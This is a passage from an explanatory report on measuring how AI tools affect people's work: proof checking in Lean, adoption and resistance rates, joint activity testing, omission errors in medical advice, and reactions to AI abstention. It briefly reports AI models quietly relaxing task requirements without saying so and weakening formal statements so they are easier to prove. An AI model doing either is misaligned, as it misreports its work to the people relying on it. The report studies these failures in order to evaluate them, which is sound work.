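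The design may also have encouraged weak conclusions, because the model had to produce a paper. If it could have reported that six days of work had not answered the question, the human reviewers might have had less to read and no overconfident claim to correct.

The reviewers assessed only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. One project failed in similar ways when it was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol. The honest reporting may not be typical. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a check of 135 AI-generated papers, none of which met all the standards scientists had set.

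None of these tests compared researchers working with AI to researchers working without it, so they can't show that AI help is worse than none. For AI research as a whole, the effect seems to be strongly positive. A METR report on Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help. Much of that work has a measurable result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of making existing systems faster and cheaper to run, where companies already use AI productively.

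### When a computer can check the answer

Mathematicians can avoid Demski's problem by having a computer check the proof. They or an AI write it in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks whether each step follows from the axioms or earlier results, regardless of how well the argument is worded. A circular proof fails because a step can't use a result that hasn't been proved yet. An AI could add the conclusion as an extra axiom, but Lean can list every axiom a proof uses.

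In a footnote, Demski suggests a way to expose convincing errors in AI-written proofs. A colleague had predicted that later models would write proofs with flaws too subtle for Demski to catch without a team of mathematicians. Demski replied that he could ask the model for a version that a machine can check, and treat the attempt as a failure if it couldn't provide one.

Cheap checking can turn a loss into a gain even if the AI is no more accurate. Suppose a mathematician needs ten hours to prove a result herself, and an AI's proof is right 20% of the time. If she needs three hours to check it by hand, and always catches a mistake, she spends 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 hours on average, an hour more than she would alone. If a computer checks it in a minute, her average falls to about eight hours. In general, the AI saves her time only if

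time to check < chance that the AI is right × time to do it alone

which here means less than two hours. With a computer checking, she could also ask for ten proofs and use any that passed. If the attempts were independent, she would have an 89% chance of getting at least one right proof. Checking all ten by hand would take 30 hours. She also no longer has to judge for herself which proofs to reject, so her resistance rate for wrong proofs is effectively 1.

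A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement someone wrote down, which may not be the one they needed. Suppose a programmer wants proof that a program sorts any list of numbers, and states formally that the output is always in ascending order. A program that deletes every number and returns an empty list meets that condition, so the checker would accept a correct proof about a useless program. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

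Someone therefore still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but an AI that writes its own statement can make it easier to prove without the user noticing. Greenblatt found that when a hard task had complicated or vague requirements, models very often relaxed them, sometimes without reporting the change, and usually in a way that made the result worthless.

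Demski says the field still lacks a good formal account of what solving the hardest parts of alignment would mean, so nobody has yet written the right statement to check. A proof checker could have rejected the circular arguments that wasted his time, but the company in Wentworth's story couldn't have used one to find out whether its plan would keep a superintelligence under control.

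## Testing people and tools together

Software can't check the answers to most questions people ask an AI tool, so the harm from a wrong answer depends on whether the user catches it. To measure that harm, researchers have to test people using the tool and compare them with people working alone.

### Two tools and one user

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two tools that answer yes-or-no questions. Tool 1 answers every question and is right 80% of the time. Tool 2 answers half of the questions, gets 95% of those right, and answers "I don't know" to the other half. An ordinary accuracy test would score Tool 1 at 80% and Tool 2 at 47.5%. Tool 1 would still win, by 60 points to 45, if a 100-question test also took off a point for each wrong answer.

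The doctor who will use the tool is right 70% of the time alone. Her adoption rate, A, is 0.8, her resistance rate, R, is 0.3, and her errors are independent of the tool's. When Tool 2 abstains, she keeps her own answer. The net-effect formula then gives these results per 100 questions:

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, tool right | 24 | 14.25 |
| Doctor right, tool wrong | 14 | 1.75 |
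| Answers she gains | 19.2 | 11.4 |
| Answers she loses | 9.8 | 1.23 |
| Net effect, all answers equal | +9.4 | +10.2 |
| Net value if a lost answer costs three gained ones | −10.2 | +7.7 |

When gained and lost right answers count equally, the tools are almost level, with Tool 2 slightly ahead. If a lost right answer counts three times as much as a gained one, Tool 1 is worse than no tool, while Tool 2 still helps.

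The reason is clearer if Tool 2 is the same program as Tool 1, set to answer only when it is confident. Both are right on 95% of the first 50 questions, so Tool 1 must be right on 65% of the other 50 to average 80%. On those other 50, the doctor gains 7.8 correct answers by using Tool 1 and loses 8.6. She loses more than she gains because, with her A and R, a tool has to be right about 67% of the time to help her.

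The next table shows the results of changing one part of the example at a time. Each cell gives the result for Tool 1, then Tool 2.

| | All answers equal | Lost answers cost three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | +9.4 / +10.2 | −10.2 / +7.7 |
| R is 0.6 | +13.6 / +10.7 | +2.4 / +9.3 |
| A is 0.34 and R is 0.8 | +5.4 / +4.5 | −0.2 / +3.8 |
| She is 90% right where Tool 2 answers and 50% right where it abstains | +9.1 / +2.2 | −6.3 / −0.9 |
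| Every error is visible (R is 1) | +19.2 / +11.4 | +19.2 / +11.4 |

Tool 2's lead with equal weights is fragile and disappears once R rises above about 0.36. If lost answers count three times as much, Tool 1 catches up only when R reaches about 0.79. The third row uses rates from Berger and colleagues' pooled data, and there too the better choice depends on how much a lost answer counts.

The fourth row shows a weakness of cautious tools. If the questions that are hard for the tool are also hard for the doctor, Tool 2 answers the questions she can already answer and gives no answer where she needs help. Tool 1's 65% is then much better than her own 50%, and with equal weights she should prefer Tool 1.

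All these figures assume that the doctor loses nothing when the tool declines to answer, and that its abstentions don't change how she treats its other answers. Only a test with real users can check these assumptions.

### What to measure

The clinic needs some of its staff to work without either tool, because a score of 80% with a tool could be better or worse than staff would get without it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, and deciding in advance how they may work together. If people only review the AI's work, for example, a good joint result is a reason to keep a reviewer but provides little evidence about other ways of sharing the job.

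The clinic also needs separate results for cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong. If the tool errs on 5% of cases, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five errors, too few to learn from. Testers can instead use 50 cases of each kind, then weight the results by the tool's real error rate. Suppose staff score 6 points higher than they would alone when the tool is right and 40 points lower when it is wrong. The weighted effect is 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 40, a gain of 3.7 points, whereas a simple average would give a loss of 17. The weighting isn't a perfect correction, because staff who see the tool fail half the time may become warier than they would be in normal work.

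Some common measures of reliance can't separate good decisions from bad ones. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice.

A and R avoid this problem, but they don't cover everything. Each question has eight possible outcomes, depending on whether the person's first answer, the tool's answer and the person's final answer are right:

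| First answer | Tool | Final answer | Older label | Effect on accuracy | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Gain | A |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | None | A |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | None | R |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Loss | R |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Gain | Neither |
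| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | None | Neither |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | None | Neither |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Loss | Neither |

The last row accounted for six of the 23 right answers that physicians abandoned after consulting CORA, even though it looks unlikely. Raees and Papangelis describe a third scheme, by Cabitza and colleagues, that gives each of the eight outcomes its own name based on whether the person ended up right or wrong. Few researchers have used it.

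A and R require people to answer before seeing the advice, which may make them think harder than they would in ordinary use. One way to work around this is to use three groups: the first works alone, the second uses the tool however it likes, and the third answers before seeing the advice. Comparing the first two gives the tool's net effect, and the third helps explain it.

Chatbots make reliance harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to classify someone who accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation, or who keeps only one paragraph of its draft. They suggest comparing people's drafts with their final versions, recording whether they open the sources, and planting errors to see whether people rely less on wrong answers than on right ones.

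They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, sometimes weeks later. They define a person as having relied too much if she used the chatbot and didn't get the result she wanted. But that would include a student who followed a chatbot's revision plan and failed an exam she would have failed anyway. Only a comparison group without the chatbot can show whether using it affected the result.

Testers should also record how serious each error is, how long people take, and how confident they are before and after seeing the advice. A tool can leave accuracy unchanged and still slow people down, as it did the experienced programmers in METR's first trial. Confidence matters because a doctor who is wrong but unsure may ask a colleague instead of acting, as a certain one probably would.

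### Joint activity testing

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who ran the study of nurses and misleading predictions, have worked since 2020 on *joint activity testing*, a method for finding out when people can no longer cope with a tool's mistakes. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe the aim as measuring how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases.

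The testers first choose a realistic task and people like those who will do it. They put the tool into a display like the one those people would use at work. In the nursing study, every participant saw a chart of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, with or without the AI's output.

Next, the testers choose cases of increasing difficulty, including some where the AI does well, some where it struggles and some where it fails. People then work through the cases with and without the tool, or with different versions of it, and the testers plot the results against difficulty. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls these plots "joint performance graphs" and says they can cover speed as well as accuracy. A gentle slope means that people adapt as the work gets harder, while a sudden drop means that the combination of person and tool is brittle.

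Suppose nurses working alone are right 75% of the time at each of four levels of challenge. With one tool they score 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. With another they score 95%, 95%, 95% and 45%. Their average is 82.5% with either tool, but at the hardest level they score 30 points lower with the second tool than with no tool.

The organisation can then decide whether to buy the tool, reject it or pay for more development. According to AI Frontiers, every AI tool the team had tested looked impressive on its own, which put organisations under pressure to start using it. When the team tested people and tools together, it found significant weaknesses every time.

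Fixing a weakness found in testing doesn't necessarily make the tool safe. Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that every test misses some failures and that a fix can introduce new ones. They therefore want testers to concentrate on whether people can notice an unexpected failure and recover from it. Ohio State University reports a related design principle: a machine should show people how it is mismatched to the real situation, even when it can't detect the mismatch itself. This is difficult. In the nursing study, Rayo said, the bar showing the AI's prediction overwhelmed the notes on patients' vital signs.

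The graphs alone don't show a tool's net effect, because they leave out how often each level of challenge occurs. If the hardest level made up only 2% of a ward's cases, the second tool in the example would raise average accuracy by about 19 points. A hospital would need its own records to estimate that share.

The method is also meant to help testers predict results beyond the cases they tried. This works only if the line keeps its shape beyond those cases, but a line that is level over ten cases could drop sharply at the eleventh. Testers also have to decide what counts as a greater challenge, and a poor choice could hide the drop.

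### What joint tests cost

Joint testing is slower and more expensive than running a model through a set of questions, as Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge. It takes careful planning and expertise in studying people at work. Most of the lab's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. The nursing study had 462, and Ohio State University says enrolment was connected to a course activity. Few hospitals could recruit that many people for each product they consider.

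*Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) states that most AI needs many test cases, but a person can get through only a few. It adds that testing with people usually happens late in development, when the design is hard to change. Morey, Rayo and Woods are creating software for building test cases and a guide to simpler analysis, so that teams with little training in statistics can run tests earlier.

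The number of answers a test needs depends on what the testers want to find out. If wrong advice cuts accuracy from 70% to 30%, about 20 independent answers in each group give a good chance of detecting the fall. The clinic would need about 40,000 answers in each group to tell a gain of 9.4 points from one of 10.2, as in the example of the two tools. Small joint tests are therefore good for finding serious harm on the cases where a tool fails, but not for ranking two good tools by their average benefit.

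### When leaving something out does more harm

In medicine, omitted advice can be more dangerous than wrong advice. Wu and colleagues tested AI systems alone on the cases from their trial with physicians. The full test, called NOHARM, has 100 such cases, 1,000 variants that change details that shouldn't affect the advice, and ratings for 4,249 possible actions. As in the trial, answers lose marks for leaving out a useful action or recommending a harmful one.

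The main analysis covered 20 language models and four AI tools made for clinicians. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could have caused severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing. That adviser made potentially severe errors in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems.

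This is good evidence against short, cautious answers that leave out important steps, but weaker evidence against a tool that declines to answer when unsure. When the tool declines, the physician still treats the patient, so the right comparison is the plan she would make on her own rather than an empty plan.

Most of the omissions were also invisible failures because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer that a doctor trusts looks the same as a complete one. An answer that listed three tests and noted uncertainty about treatment would at least show the doctor where to keep looking. Wu and colleagues' results therefore support fuller answers and clearer warnings about gaps, but don't settle when a model should decline to answer.

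Abstention is especially risky in triage, where staff decide which patients need care first. Sending a healthy person for an unnecessary test usually does less harm than telling someone with a heart attack to wait. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, use a standard formula for when to act:

threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

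Here the harm comes from treating someone who doesn't have the illness, and the benefit from treating someone who does. If the benefit is 20 times the harm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A triage tool should then raise the alarm for a patient with a 10% chance of a heart attack, even though nine out of ten such alarms would be false. A tool that raised the alarm only when the chance reached 75% would miss most of the patients it was meant to find, and staff might take the lack of an alarm as reassurance.

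Liu and colleagues cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health made the dangerous error of rating up to 52% of written emergency cases as less urgent than they were.

Telling a model which errors matter more may not be enough to fix this. Liu and colleagues gave four open models descriptions of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. They also told the models how much worse one kind of error was than the other, from a missed case being 20 times worse to a false alarm being 20 times worse. The worse a missed case is relative to a false alarm, the more readily a model should answer "high".

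Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly in both directions. A larger number often shifted the answers the same way, whichever error it described. The researchers could estimate a woman's risk from the models' internal activity about as well as standard statistical methods could from her data, so the models had the relevant information but didn't reliably combine it with how serious each error was said to be.

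The four models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, are old and far weaker than the leading ones, which may follow such instructions better. The task was also diabetes prediction, not triage. Still, before relying on a model, a hospital can easily run the same kind of check by changing the stated costs and the wording and seeing whether the answers change as they should.

### How people react to abstention

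People may change how they treat a tool's advice once it starts to abstain. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never found out whether they had been right.

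One group got advice every time. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when it judged that this would help, and on two decisions the AI displayed "No advice available." Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skills highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
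| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept advice. The others tended to become less willing, though that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, and it depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how well they chose before seeing the advice.

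This could help experts accept good advice, which they often reject. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists tended to ignore correct AI advice that contradicted them. They also cite a study of three radiology departments in which staff in two stopped using the AI's suggestions because weighing them took too much effort. In the finance experiment, self-rated experts who always got advice became less willing to take it as the session went on. Among those whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%. With the AI that sometimes abstained, it went from 61% to 67%.

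Wolczynski and colleagues think abstention spared the experts some effort. The experts reported less mental effort with the AI that abstained, 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. But the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose.

Perhaps the comparison group found some of its advice annoying. Its AI recommended a different good option in cases where the other group's AI abstained, even to people who had already chosen well. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people the AI had disagreed with more often later accepted less advice, but with 115 self-rated experts, they could have missed a moderate effect.

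The experiment can't show whether abstention protects people from wrong advice, because every piece of advice the AI gave was sound. The researchers also chose at random when the AI would abstain. This design let them separate people's reaction to abstention from any improvement in the advice, but the results contain no information about R. Experts who become more willing to follow a tool would gain from its right answers and lose from its wrong ones. Accepting more advice didn't always improve the choice, since some participants only switched from one good option to another. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that abstention improved the experts' final choices relative to everyone else's.

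Even a small drop in acceptance could change which of the two example tools comes out ahead. If Tool 2's abstentions lowered A by the same proportion as among the less confident participants, from 0.8 to about 0.74, its net effect with equal weights would fall from 10.2 points to just under Tool 1's 9.4. If lost answers counted three times as much, Tool 2 would still be well ahead.

### One score or several

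Researchers disagree about whether to combine all this into one score. Morey, Rayo and Woods oppose it because frequent small gains can hide a rare disaster. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the team's two minimum requirements are testing people and AI together and testing across both strong and weak AI performance.

Averages can also hide differences between users. In the finance experiment, the rise among self-rated experts and the fall among everyone else would almost exactly cancel out if the groups were weighted by size. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that abstention made no difference.

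Wu and colleagues use a single main score for NOHARM. It combines how many of a system's recommendations were appropriate with how many of the appropriate actions it covered, and weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. With a single score, they can rank dozens of systems, and developers can aim for a target that includes severity. They also publish the rate of severe errors and the share that were omissions, so readers can examine these separately from the ranking.

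Wu and colleagues chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to them hardly affected the order of the models. That is a sensible way to make a ranking stable. But the weights don't estimate how much worse severe harm is for patients, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the top model would do its own patients the most good.

Someone who has to pick one tool must weigh the different errors somehow, even if the test doesn't assign weights. Counting every answer equally is a choice of weights too, and usually a poor one in medicine. If the test reports a dozen separate figures instead, a vendor can advertise the most flattering one.

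Testers can support both uses by publishing the answers gained and lost separately, grouped by severity, along with any overall score and its weights. The two tools' net effects, 9.4 and 10.2, aren't enough to work out what happens when lost answers count for more. Readers who also know that Tool 1 gains 19.2 and loses 9.8, while Tool 2 gains 11.4 and loses 1.23, can give losses any weight they like. Dividing gains by losses gives the weight above which each tool is worse than none, which is about 2 for Tool 1 and about 9 for Tool 2. But that ratio can't replace the net effect, because a tool that gained one answer in a thousand and lost none would have the best possible ratio and still be almost useless.

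Some abilities are hard to measure by counting right and wrong answers. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that joint tests would encourage developers to improve skills that current tests undervalue, such as asking the user good questions. In a joint test, the result for the man with the sore calf depends on whether the model asks about his breathing, which a test can't measure if it gives the model all his symptoms at the start.
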